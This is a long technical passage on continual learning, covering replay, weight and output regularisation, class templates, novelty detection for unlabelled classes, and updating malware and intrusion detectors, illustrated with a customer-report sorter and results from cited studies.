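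Much research on learning new classes forbids access to old data. Ashtekar and colleagues propose limiting memory and computation instead. A social media platform that sorts posts, for example, already stores years of them for its users' profiles, so its real constraint is the computation needed for training. Ashtekar and colleagues also doubt that deleting examples protects privacy much, since others have reconstructed training data from trained networks. Even so, a company that has promised to delete reports after ninety days must delete them.

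### Replay

With replay, the team stores a sample of the examples after each update, mixes them with the new ones at the next update, and trains as usual. Billing complaints and reports of stolen accounts then appear in the same training run, so the loss directly penalizes confusing the two classes. Replay works for both instance-incremental and class-incremental learning, provided the team is allowed to keep some old data.

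The team can choose the sample at random or by herding, the method that Rebuffi and colleagues used in iCaRL. Write φ(x) for the features of example x and μ for the average features of its class. Herding picks examples one at a time, and the k-th pick is the x that minimises

‖μ − (φ(x) + φ(p₁) + … + φ(pₖ₋₁)) / k‖,

where p₁ to pₖ₋₁ are the earlier picks. The average of the stored examples therefore stays close to the class average. Suppose a class has four examples with a single feature, whose values are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average is 4, and herding without repeats picks 3, then 2, then 10, then 1. When memory runs short, the team deletes from the end of this list. If only two examples remain, they are 3 and 2, and the unusual example is gone.

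More elaborate uses of stored examples rarely help. A-GEM, for instance, uses them only to change training steps that would raise the loss on old examples. In tests by van de Ven and colleagues, ordinary replay beat A-GEM in every class-incremental and domain-incremental comparison. Training on examples from a generative model avoids storing real ones, but this worked far better on digits than on photographs, which are harder to generate.

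### A replay budget for the report sorter

Suppose the company is allowed to keep 1,200 old reports, 400 from each of the three original classes, and the autumn increment contains 2,800 reports of stolen accounts. At two kilobytes each, the old reports take up 2.4 megabytes, so storage is not a problem. Storing 1,200 uncompressed one-megapixel colour photographs would take 3.6 gigabytes.

If the team shuffles all 4,000 reports, a batch of 100 contains on average 70 reports of stolen accounts and 10 reports from each old class. Training then pushes the average predicted probability of a stolen account towards 70%, even if only 5% of incoming reports are about stolen accounts. Weighting the newest of N increments by 1/N, as van de Ven and colleagues did, would lower this to 50%, still twice the 25% that would result from weighting the four classes equally.

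Drawing 25 reports from each class for every batch balances the classes exactly, but it repeats the old reports more often. One pass through the 2,800 new reports takes 112 batches, which use 8,400 old reports, so the model trains on each stored report seven times. After ten passes it has trained on each one 70 times and may have memorised it.

Equal shares also make the model predict rare classes too often. The company may want that for stolen accounts, if missing one is much worse than a false alarm. Otherwise it can correct each class's score by adding

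log(share of real reports / share of training batch).

For stolen accounts this is log(5% / 25%), or about −1.6.

After the update, the company has to make room for the fourth class. Zhou and colleagues describe two common rules: keep a fixed number of examples per class, or fix the total and divide it equally. A third option is to keep a random sample of everything received so far. Suppose the number of classes later doubles from four to eight, and abuse falls from 2% of all past reports to 1%:

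| Rule | Abuse reports kept with four classes | Abuse reports kept with eight classes | Total kept with eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of 1,200 | 300 | 150 | 1,200 |
| Random sample of 1,200 | 24 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 300 per class | 300 | 300 | 2,400 |

Equal shares protect a rare class much better than a random sample does, but the class still loses half its examples. If one abuse report in a hundred contains a threat of violence, a random sample of 300 abuse reports has about a 5% chance of including no threats, and a sample of 150 has about a 22% chance. Herding may be worse for these rare cases because it favours examples that represent the average.

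The company could divide the memory unequally, keeping 300 reports each for abuse and stolen accounts and 100 for each of the other six classes. Billing complaints arrive every week, so the next increment will replace any the company deletes, but it can't replace a deleted report of a rare kind of abuse until another customer sends one.

### Protecting weights or outputs

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old examples during an update. After training on the old data, the team makes one more pass through them to estimate how much each weight matters, and stores that estimate along with the weight's value. The next update minimises the loss on the new data plus a penalty:

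loss on new data + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old training, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.5λ if its importance is 4, but only 0.0125λ if its importance is 0.1. In the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested, each earlier increment adds its own penalty. For a network with 100 million weights, the stored values and importances take up about 0.8 gigabytes per increment.

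The importance formula shows why EWC can't compare an old class with a new one. It averages the following quantity over the old examples:

Σₖ pₖ (rate of change of log pₖ as θᵢ changes)².

For the bias of class j, this works out to pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). If the old sorter gave billing a probability of 80% on a billing complaint, that complaint contributes 0.16 to the importance of the billing bias. If the sorter also had an unused output reserved for stolen accounts, with a probability of 0.1%, the same complaint would contribute only 0.001 to the importance of that output's bias. If the output didn't exist yet, the penalty wouldn't cover its bias at all. EWC therefore holds the billing score fairly steady but leaves the stolen-account score free to rise above it on billing complaints.

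EWC makes more sense when the classes stay fixed, because the weights it protects are then the ones the model still needs. Even with fixed classes, it closed only about a tenth of the gap to joint training in the experiments on digits and photographs.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) protects outputs instead of weights. The team runs the old model on the new examples, records its probabilities, and trains the updated model to match them while also learning the correct labels. The distillation part of the loss for one example is

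−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ,

where qₖ is the old model's probability for class k and pₖ is the updated model's. Both models divide their scores by a temperature, usually 2, before applying softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then give 51%, 31% and 19% instead of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the less likely classes have more influence on training.

LwF needs only the old model, which the team can delete once it has recorded the model's outputs on the new examples. But it preserves the old model's behaviour only on those examples. The outputs for a report about a stolen account may show how the old model ranks billing against abuse, but not how high the stolen-account score should be on a billing complaint. LwF works best when the new examples resemble the old ones, which is more likely when the classes stay fixed. If the team may store old examples, it can distil on those as well, as iCaRL does.

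### Templates for each class

A template method describes each class separately and makes the comparison when it classifies an input. iCaRL uses the average features of a class as its template. Its update has four steps:

1. Record the old network's outputs for the old classes on both the new and the stored examples.
2. Train on all these examples, using the correct labels for the new classes and the recorded outputs for the old ones.
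3. Cut each old class's stored set to its new share of the memory, and choose examples of the new classes by herding.
4. Recompute every class's average features from its stored examples, and give each input the label of the nearest average.

The last step removes a weakness of ordinary output weights. When training changes the features, the weights for an old class no longer fit them. iCaRL stores examples and passes them through the updated network, so its templates change with the features. Van de Ven and colleagues found that iCaRL clearly beat ordinary replay only when the memory was fairly small.

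A generative classifier goes further by training a separate model for each class. As Ashtekar and colleagues point out, the order of the classes makes no difference, because no class's model depends on another class's data. The company could train the stolen-account model on stolen accounts alone. However, memory and computation grow with every class, and such classifiers are usually less accurate than ordinary ones when all the data are available at once.

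Templates help less when the classes stay fixed, because ordinary training already compares the classes with each other. A single average may also poorly describe billing complaints from two countries. The company could store one template per country for each class and accept a match with either.

### Temporary output weights

Lomonaco and Maltoni designed a simpler method for CORe50, called CWR, that stores no examples. It freezes the layers that compute the features and keeps two sets of output weights, one temporary and one permanent. Before each batch, CWR resets the temporary weights to small random values. It trains them on the batch, then copies the weights for the classes in that batch into the permanent set, which the model uses to classify inputs.

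Training on new classes therefore can't lower the kept scores of old ones. The fresh start matters: accuracy was significantly worse when Lomonaco and Maltoni left it out, or when they used a single set and froze the weights of old classes. If a class returns, CWR averages its new weights with the kept ones:

kept weight = (n × old kept weight + temporary weight) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of earlier batches that contained the class. A weight of 0.6 after two batches becomes 0.7 if the third gives 0.9.

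CWR suits a device with little memory when the data stream brings new classes and old ones sometimes return. However, it never compares classes from different batches during training, and in CORe50's first mixed protocol it reached only about half the accuracy of joint training.

### Separate components and a selector

A team can also train a separate component for each group of classes and freeze it afterwards. Unless each input comes with its group identified, as in task-incremental learning, the system then needs a selector to choose the component. Some safety filters for language models work similarly, with a router that chooses among specialised filters.

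The selector can consist of one out-of-distribution detector for each component. Earlier systems trained these detectors on stored examples from other groups. In *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025) asked whether the stored examples were necessary and compared their method, BUILD, with an earlier one, MORE.

Both methods start from a pre-trained image network and leave its weights frozen. For each group of classes, they train small added layers, called adapters, and an output layer, called a head. MORE also trains each head to recognise stored images from other groups as foreign, and later retrains the older heads on images from newer groups. BUILD trains each head on its own group only. To classify an image, it runs every head and picks the class with the best score. One of the scores Gupta and colleagues used is

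log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)),

which is high when a head gives at least one of its n classes a high score. It worked better in combination with a measure of how close the image's features were to the averages of the head's classes.

The table compares final accuracy, with each method using the basic version of the scoring that suited it. MORE stored 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the other datasets. Gupta and colleagues did not run MORE's retraining step on Tiny ImageNet.

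| Test | MORE | MORE without retraining old heads | BUILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 groups | 90.2% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 groups | 70.4% | 71.7% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 69.9% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 groups | | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 groups | | 61.9% | 64.6% |

BUILD did about as well without stored images and trained in about half the time MORE took. Gupta and colleagues name higher forgetting as its main limitation. On CIFAR-100 split into ten groups, average forgetting was 8.6 points for BUILD and 3.1 for MORE without the retraining step, but 22.4 for full MORE. They give no joint-training result, so it is unclear how much accuracy all three still lose.

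BUILD also stores some information from the training data, because its distance measure needs averages and other statistics. Whether those statistics count as personal data is a question for the company's lawyers. Ashtekar and colleagues warn that even simple class templates can leak information about examples.

### Frozen features and class statistics

Large pre-trained models make templates much more useful. If the model's features already separate most classes, the team can freeze the features and store only statistics. For an autumn update, the team then runs the new reports through the model and averages the results. This works even if every report is about a stolen account.

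Averages alone ignore how much each class varies. Suppose that on one feature, billing complaints average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, while stolen accounts average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A report with the value 3 is nearer to the stolen-account average, but it lies two standard deviations from that average and only one from the billing average. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, use a score that takes this into account:

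score = −½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − ½ log|Σ|.

Here z is the list of features, μ is the class average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The second term offsets the advantage that widely spread classes would otherwise have. In the example, billing scores −1.6 and stolen accounts score −2.0, so the classifier correctly allows for the greater variety of billing complaints.

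A class with few examples gives an unreliable covariance matrix, so TAP blends it with one pooled over all classes. TAP uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text to comparable features. It combines the score above with a comparison between the image and descriptions of each class. Across nine datasets, TAP had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested. *HyCal* (2026) applies a similar idea to classes with only a few examples, storing an average, an inverse covariance matrix and the number of examples for each class.

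Statistics can take up more space than examples. With 512 features, one covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct numbers, or about half a megabyte, as much as 171 uncompressed CIFAR images. Sharing one matrix across all classes avoids most of this storage.

Another advantage of the shared matrix is that ten updates give the same classifier as one calculation on all the data, because the matrix is computed from sums, which don't depend on the order of the updates. The survey *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (Momeni and Liu, 2025) reports that one such method, KLDA, matched the accuracy of fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on all classes together, for both text and images. KLDA first maps the frozen features into a larger space where the classes are easier to separate. KLDA is Momeni and Liu's own method, and although they call class-incremental learning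 ready for real applications, they knew of no report of anyone using it in practice.

### Changing inputs with a pre-trained model

Frozen features do less well when the inputs change. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning*, tested this on sets of images whose classes stay the same while their source or style changes, for example from photographs to clip art. Their method, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, updates the features and the output weights separately:

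1. Fine-tune the pre-trained network on the new domain, and record how far each weight moved from its pre-trained value.
2. Add a fraction of that movement to a merged network, which already contains fractions of the movements from earlier domains. The fraction is larger if fine-tuning left the class averages in similar positions.
3. Freeze the merged network and train output weights for the new domain on its features.
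4. Adjust the output weights of earlier domains by blending in the new weights of similar classes.

The last step is necessary because the old output weights no longer fit the merged features, and the method stores no old images for retraining them. Each class has one set of output weights per domain. If the clip-art weights for "lion" score highest on a photograph of a lion, the answer is still correct.

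All the methods in the table started from the same pre-trained network. The figures are final accuracy averaged over five domain orders. Replay stored ten images per class. The task in CDDB is to classify images as real or fake.

| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet | CORe50 | CDDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.2% | 38.8% | 76.2% | 50.1% |
| Frozen features, class averages | 75.7% | 44.1% | 74.8% | 63.4% |
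| Frozen features, RanPAC | 82.3% | 54.8% | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| Replay | 83.8% | 61.2% | 92.2% | 63.2% |
| Dual consolidation | 86.9% | 67.0% | 94.5% | 85.1% |

RanPAC also keeps the features frozen, but it projects them into a larger space and accounts for how they vary together. It beat plain averages by 7 to 17 points, so the simple classifier causes much of their weakness. Dual consolidation added another 5 to 13 points. In a separate breakdown on CDDB, merging the networks raised accuracy from 63.4% to 74.2%, and the remaining steps brought it to 82.4%.

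Replay with only ten images per class came second on three of the four tests. A team that may keep a few examples from each domain could reasonably try replay first because it is much simpler. Zhou, Cai and colleagues also note that merging depends on a pre-trained network that generalises well, so it may not help a small model trained from scratch.

### Does pre-training narrow the difference?

Pre-training alone doesn't make new classes as easy to learn as new instances. The network in the CORe50 comparison was pre-trained on ImageNet, yet plain fine-tuning ended at about 55% accuracy with new instances and 11% with new classes. Momeni and Liu likewise argue that a method that can't separate classes learned at different times still can't do so when it starts from a better network.

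The difference shrinks when the team also freezes the features and gives each class a template. New classes then can't damage old ones, and the model compares all of them when it classifies an input. Changing inputs may become harder to handle than new classes, because the frozen features may not suit the new domain. The results above fit this idea but don't prove it, since none of these experiments tests a template method with frozen features on the same images in both settings.

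A test can also exaggerate the benefit if the pre-training data already included the "new" classes. To avoid this, Gupta and colleagues used a network from the earlier work on MORE, whose pre-training left out 389 ImageNet classes that resembled those in the CIFAR datasets. A language model's pre-training data probably included many accounts of stolen passwords, so its features may work well for the company's fourth class but much less well for a new kind of machine fault.

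### Where to start

Each suggestion below still needs checking against the two reference models.

| Setting | Data the team may keep | First method to try |
|---|---|---|
| Any | All of it, with affordable training | Joint retraining |
| Same classes | A small sample | Replay, with examples from every class and source |
| Same classes, small model | Only the old model | Blended labels with slow averaging, as in the method of Nie and colleagues |
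| Same classes in a new domain, large pre-trained model | Only model weights | Dual consolidation |
| New classes | A small sample | Replay with balanced batches |
| New classes, good pre-trained features | Class statistics | Frozen features with class averages and a shared covariance matrix |
| New classes | Only the old model | Collect fresh examples of the old classes and use replay; if that is impossible, try LwF |
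| New and returning classes | A small sample | Replay with space reserved for rare classes |
| New classes, with the group known for every input | Only the old components | A separate component for each group |

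## Noticing a class that nobody has labelled

Every update method described so far starts from labelled examples of the new class. Benchmarks supply these at set times, but when customers start reporting stolen accounts, nobody tells the company that its list of classes is incomplete. Until someone notices, the sorter files each of these reports under billing, faults or abuse.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

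Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the model already has. Suppose a customer writes that a stranger used their account to buy things, and the released sorter scores the report 5 for billing, 1 for faults and 2 for abuse. Billing gets 94% of the probability. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of −1, −5 and −4 also give billing 94%, even though these low scores may mean the report fits none of the classes well.

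A more accurate classifier can make the same mistake. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier has no reason to learn more than what separates its own classes, as in Lesort and colleagues' example of white and black cats and dogs. A model that tells cars from trucks may therefore confidently label a dog "truck". Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect photographs of dogs by measuring how far their features were from those of the training images. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and this method did barely better than chance.

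The company's usual accuracy check won't reveal the problem, because its test set contains only the three old classes. A sorter that scored 95% in summer still scores 95% in autumn, even though it misfiles every stolen-account case.

### From a flagged input to a labelled class

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, describe a cycle in which a system rejects unfamiliar inputs, discovers new classes among them and then learns those classes incrementally. In practice, a team can follow five steps:

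1. Score each input for novelty.
2. Flag the inputs whose score passes a threshold.
3. Group similar flagged inputs.
4. Have people decide what each group contains.
5. Label examples and update the model.

The simplest novelty score is the model's highest class probability, where a low value suggests a novel input. Another is the distance from the input's features to those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. A third is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which accounts for how the features vary together, as TAP's score does.

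A team that adds an "other" class to the model has to guess in advance what will belong in it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice.

The team has no examples of the unknown class, so it sets the threshold using held-out examples of known classes, for example at the value that accepts 95% of them. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% as long as the known inputs don't change, but the detection rate depends on what the new class looks like. Li and colleagues found that, at this setting, scores based on a model's outputs missed over 60% of unknown images on average. With a language model trained to classify pairs of sentences, such scores missed more than 92% of inputs from a different sentence-pair task.

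A clustering program can look for dense groups of inputs without knowing how many new classes there are, but it still needs a criterion for similarity. Zhu and colleagues point out that a program could group red flowers with red cars by colour, or with yellow flowers by kind. Features learned from the old classes offer some guidance, so a new class that resembles the old ones is easier to group once it has been flagged, although it is harder to flag in the first place.

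### One new input in ten thousand

Suppose a large monitoring system receives one million inputs a day, and 100 of them belong to a new class. Its detector flags 90% of the new class and 1% of everything else:

- New-class inputs flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Precision: 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

About one flag in 112 comes from the new class. Catching all 100 inputs from that class would raise precision to only 1.0%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%.

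Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. A detector with a lower false-alarm rate may also miss more attacks, so *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) calls for reporting false-alarm and detection rates from the same detector, threshold and test set. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events and discussing the workload that false alarms create.

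Grouping flags lets people judge many at once, though it doesn't make any single flag more reliable. A reviewer who reads 100 flags at random has a 41% chance of seeing no new-class input, and a single odd input is easy to dismiss. If a program sorts the flags into 200 groups and most of the 90 new inputs land in the same one, a reviewer who reads five inputs from each group reads 1,000 in total and sees the same unfamiliar problem five times in one group.

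*DEFEAT* (2026), a system for detecting ransomware, sorts 20,944 fragments of file activity into 256 clusters. Checking five fragments per cluster would take 1,280 inspections, 94% fewer than checking every fragment.

This works only if the groups are fairly pure. If the 90 new inputs end up in a group of 900, someone who reads five inputs from it at random will see none of the new ones 59% of the time. Collecting flagged inputs for longer can help, since a week would bring 630 from the new class, perhaps enough to form their own group.

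### The decision selects the update

Once people have read a group, their decision determines which setting the team is in:

| What the group contains | Setting | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| A new class | Class-incremental | Adds an output, labels examples and trains them against the old classes |
| An unfamiliar form of an old class | Instance-incremental | Keeps the outputs and adds the examples under their existing label |
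| Noise, such as spam or damaged files | Neither | Leaves the classes alone and filters or repairs the inputs |

If the company treats billing complaints from the new country as a new class, it trains the sorter to separate two kinds of report that should get the same answer. If it files reports of stolen accounts under abuse, it may not notice the problem because its accuracy figures may still look fine.

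Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, describe a malware-family classifier that makes this distinction. They trained it on eight families, then tested it on 4,000 later samples from those families and 4,000 samples from eight unseen ones. The system flags a sample that lies too far from every known cluster. It flagged 84% of the samples from unseen families, but also 32% of the later samples from known ones. Without the flag, it would have correctly labelled more than half of the known-family samples it flagged.

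The system stores flagged samples until at least ten form a dense cluster, then turns the cluster's average into a template. The template gets a new label if the samples belong to a new family, or is added under the existing label if they are an evolved form of an old one. Once the system has collected 100 samples of a new family, it retrains the network on them and the original data. Guldemir and colleagues don't retrain for evolved forms because there are usually too few flagged samples of them.

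Guldemir and colleagues measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The extra templates raised average F1 on evolved families from 0.90 to 0.95. On new families, F1 reached 0.85 with templates and 0.94 after retraining. The researchers tested new and evolved families in separate experiments, so these scores don't account for errors from mistaking one for the other.

The detector caught only 20% of samples from one unseen family, vobfus. This malware often installs two other families, fareit and zbot, which were both in the training data. Vobfus still overlapped with one of these families when the researchers left out the other, and formed a separate cluster only when they left out both. Stolen-account reports that mention a strange charge could go unnoticed in the same way, because they resemble billing complaints.

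### Can a score tell a new class from a new form?

A model that identifies wildlife may be trained on daylight photographs but receive infrared images at night. A known species in infrared can differ more from the training photographs than a new species photographed by day. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) gives this as a case where a novelty detector can wrongly reject known classes.

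Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested this confusion directly in *ImageNet-OOD*. They collected images of 637 new classes that otherwise looked much like ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested whether novelty scores could separate them from both ordinary and altered images of known classes. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random new-class image as more novel than a random known-class image, which is 50% for guessing.

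| Novelty score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

Most results for altered images are below 50%, so the detectors usually scored familiar objects in an unfamiliar style as more novel than new objects. More elaborate scores didn't solve this. The highest probability was better at finding images that the model would misclassify for any reason, reaching 76% to 81% on the same three sets of altered images. A novelty score can therefore help people choose which inputs to read, but it can't reliably show whether an input belongs to a new class.

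More recent work suggests that a detector can do better if it adapts to the incoming data. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same kinds of corruption to known and unknown images, as when fog affects everything a camera sees. On ImageNet, AUROC fell from 86.9% to 72.8% for detection by highest probability, and from 75.9% to 37.8% for detection by nearest neighbours. Distances to the training data became misleading because all the incoming images had moved away from it.

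DART keeps two running averages of features, one for inputs that seem known and one for inputs that seem new. It scores each input by its relative distance to the two averages, then updates them with the latest batch. It needs no labels or training data. In a test on corrupted images, it raised AUROC to 89.1%.

The main tests were favourable to DART because half the images in every batch were unknown. Lee and colleagues report that tracking still works when only 1% are unknown, if it starts from good initial averages, but the new class in the monitoring example is a hundred times rarer than that. They also tested DART only on images, and its AUROC fell to 68% when they mixed unknown images from five very different sources.

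The company can run a similar test before it relies on a score. It could train a copy of the sorter without the abuse class, then compare how often the detector flags abuse reports with how often it flags billing complaints from the new country. If the rates are equal, the score doesn't separate a new class from a new form of an old one in the company's own data. A higher rate for abuse reports would be less conclusive, since the next new class may resemble an old one more closely than abuse does.

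### Testing on attacks that come later

Network monitoring involves both problems, because ordinary traffic takes new forms while new kinds of attack appear. In *ACORN-IDS*, Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing (2026) designed a detector for this situation and tested it on five intrusion datasets. They split each dataset into four or five stages with different attack types. In one scenario only the attacks changed between stages, while in the other the ordinary traffic changed too.

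At each stage, the detector receives a small set of verified normal traffic and a large unlabelled stream that also contains attacks. It learns in three steps:

1. It clusters the stream and treats a cluster as normal if at least one verified example falls in it. It treats the other clusters as suspicious.
2. It trains a network to pull the features of normal and suspicious traffic apart, replaying stored examples from earlier stages.
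3. It learns to compress and reconstruct the features of verified normal traffic. Inputs that it reconstructs badly get a high novelty score.

The threshold is the average reconstruction error on held-out normal traffic plus two standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, this gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.3%.

After each stage, Fuhrman and colleagues tested the detector on the attack types from every stage. Results on earlier stages measure forgetting, and results on later stages measure how well the detector catches attacks it has not yet encountered. Average F1 on these future attacks was 52.6% when only the attacks changed and 57.2% when normal traffic changed too. When both changed, it ranged from 28.6% to 81.6% across the datasets.

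An existing detector called SLAD did slightly better on future attacks in the second scenario, with 58.7%, although it learned only from normal traffic. After the final stage, when the stream had already included every attack type, ACORN-IDS had an average F1 18% higher than the next best method. Learning from the unlabelled stream therefore seems to help more with attacks already in the stream than with those still to come.

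Forgetting was low, with F1 on earlier stages falling by 1.9 points in the first scenario and 0.7 in the second. However, the published formula divides by more terms than it adds up. If Fuhrman and colleagues used it to calculate these figures, a plain average over the earlier stages would give losses of about 4.3 and 1.6 points, which are still fairly small.

The tests are easier than real monitoring in some ways. The researchers chose the order of attacks, and attacks make up between 7% and 49% of each dataset. If one input in ten thousand were new, with the same 90% detection rate as before and a 2.3% false-alarm rate, only about one flag in 257 would be correct. Someone also has to verify fresh normal traffic at every stage.

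ACORN-IDS labels traffic only as normal or attack. A security team can use its output to spot suspicious traffic, but people still have to group the flagged traffic and name the attack before a classifier can learn it as a new class.

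## Malware and network intrusion detectors

Makers of security software have to update their detectors constantly. Every day, AV-TEST, an institute that tests antivirus products, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, receives over a million new files. *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022) estimates that a detector's training data can grow past a billion examples during its lifetime. If a software maker drops old examples from the training data to save time, attackers can reuse old malware instead of writing new programs.

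Antivirus companies usually check a file in two steps. The first model classifies it as malicious or benign. Malware and ordinary software both change over time, but these two outputs never do, so updates to this model are instance-incremental. If the file is malicious, a second model identifies its family, which is a group of programs that share much of their code and behaviour. Each newly recognised family adds an output, so updates to the second model are class-incremental. For example, the banking trojan Zeus has grown since 2006 into 556 versions in 35 families. The first version in a new family is another "malicious" example for the first model but a new class for the second.

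### Eleven methods against a simple sample

In 2022, Rahman and colleagues tested eleven continual-learning methods on both questions. The methods included parameter regularisation and replay of generated or stored examples. They also ran a task-incremental version that gave the model the group of families each file belonged to. Their main dataset, EMBER, describes a million Windows files, mostly from 2018, and they split it by month for the first question. For the second question, about families, they also used 4,525 Android malware samples from 18 families in Drebin.

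| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Malicious or benign, by month | None of the eleven methods was effective |
| New families | Ten did poorly, and iCaRL did only marginally better |
| New families, with the group given | Several worked reasonably well |

In some tests, the accuracy of incremental learning was more than 70 percentage points lower than that of joint training. When the model's outputs were fixed, retraining on the new data plus 20% to 50% of the stored data beat all eleven incremental-learning methods and reduced the amount of training by 35% to 50% compared with joint training.

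The failure with fixed outputs is surprising because that is the easier setting on most image benchmarks. The simple approach stored a fifth of EMBER's labelled files, which is well over 100,000 examples, whereas the image tests described earlier stored a few thousand at most. The 2022 results therefore strongly support keeping old malware, but they don't show how few well-chosen examples would be enough.

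### Choosing examples for variety

Three years later, the same researchers and a fourth colleague found in *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) that malware varies widely even within a family, so a model needs many different samples to learn what the family looks like. MADAR is also a replay method, but it stores a mixture of typical and unusual samples, whereas herding tends to drop the unusual ones.

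It finds the unusual samples with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values until each sample stands alone. Outliers need few splits. If four samples have the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 on some feature, a random cut between 1 and 10 has a 78% chance of isolating the 10.

Rahman and colleagues first tested MADAR on about 758,000 Android apps from 2008 to 2016, divided by year. Using 50,000 training samples, MADAR came within 0.4 percentage points of the average accuracy of joint training, which used 680,000. In a second test, they took the 100 largest suitable malware families in EMBER, started with 50 and added five at a time. With a budget of 20,000 samples, MADAR's average accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier method. These averages cover every step of the sequence, so accuracy after the last update may be lower.

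The 0.4-point accuracy gap is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because only about one app in ten was malware. If all the extra errors were missed malware, they would amount to nearly 4% of the malicious apps. Rahman and colleagues say that F1, precision and recall supported the same conclusions, but they published only the accuracy figures. The 19-point lead in the family result, at the same budget, is harder to dismiss. It suggests that the choice of examples matters a lot for malware, even though elaborate uses of stored examples seldom helped on images.

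### Malware that an update stops catching

In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured regressions separately for malware, as the share of malicious test apps that the previous version caught and the updated version misses. Antivirus products also use signatures, which still catch exact copies of known malware after an update, but a slightly modified copy can get past them, and detecting it then depends on the model.

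The experiments used two collections of Android apps, each split into three-month increments. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware, and TESSERACT covers 2014 to 2018. After each update, a small neural network was tested on apps from the current and earlier periods.

Their remedy is a penalty that Yan and colleagues designed for image models. For each training example x, it adds a multiple of

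[α + β × c(x)] × ½ ‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

to the loss. Here f(x) and f_old(x) are the outputs of the new and old models, and c(x) is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Ghiani and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5, so changing a correct answer costs 1.5 times as much as changing a wrong one.

| Method | ELSA, regressions | ELSA, recall | TESSERACT, regressions | TESSERACT, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
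| Plain fine-tuning | 3.17% | 84.00% | 2.92% | 84.89% |
| Replay with 200 stored apps | 2.76% | 83.19% | 2.28% | 85.67% |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 1.05% | 83.68% | 1.75% | 81.30% |
| Joint training | 1.16% | 87.08% | 0.54% | 92.28% |

On ELSA, the penalty cut regressions by two thirds and barely lowered recall. It also reduced false alarms, so F1 rose from 84.5% to 86.5%. On TESSERACT, it prevented fewer regressions and lowered recall by 3.6 points, and F1 fell from 88.8% to 88.0%.

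The penalty lowers recall more on apps from current and later periods. On TESSERACT, it reduced regressions from 2.09% to 0.76% but lowered recall from 70.8% to 61.9%. Out of 1,000 malicious apps, the updated model would have about 13 fewer regressions per update but would miss 89 more apps overall. That looks like it does more harm than good unless old malware is much more dangerous than new malware. The penalty also lowered recall on ELSA, from 76.3% to 63.9%, for a larger network that takes an app's code instructions as input.

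Ghiani and colleagues found that raising α reduced regressions but lowered F1. F1 may fall because, with α at 1, the formula's penalty also pulls the new model towards the old answer on malware that the old model missed. Distillation conflicts with corrections in the same way. They recommend the remedy where the return of an old threat would be damaging, and say that detecting new threats may matter more where malware quickly becomes obsolete.

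They also taught a model 100 malware families, ten at a time, with 1,000 stored apps. Replay averaged 77.7% accuracy with a regression rate of 7.7% on the earlier families, against 90.8% and 1.5% for joint training. Adding the penalty to replay lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points and regressions by about half a point. The penalty helped more when they combined replay with EWC, raising accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%. New families therefore seem to cause more regressions than new examples of malware do, though the family test used a different dataset. Yan and colleagues saw the same pattern with new classes in their photograph tests.

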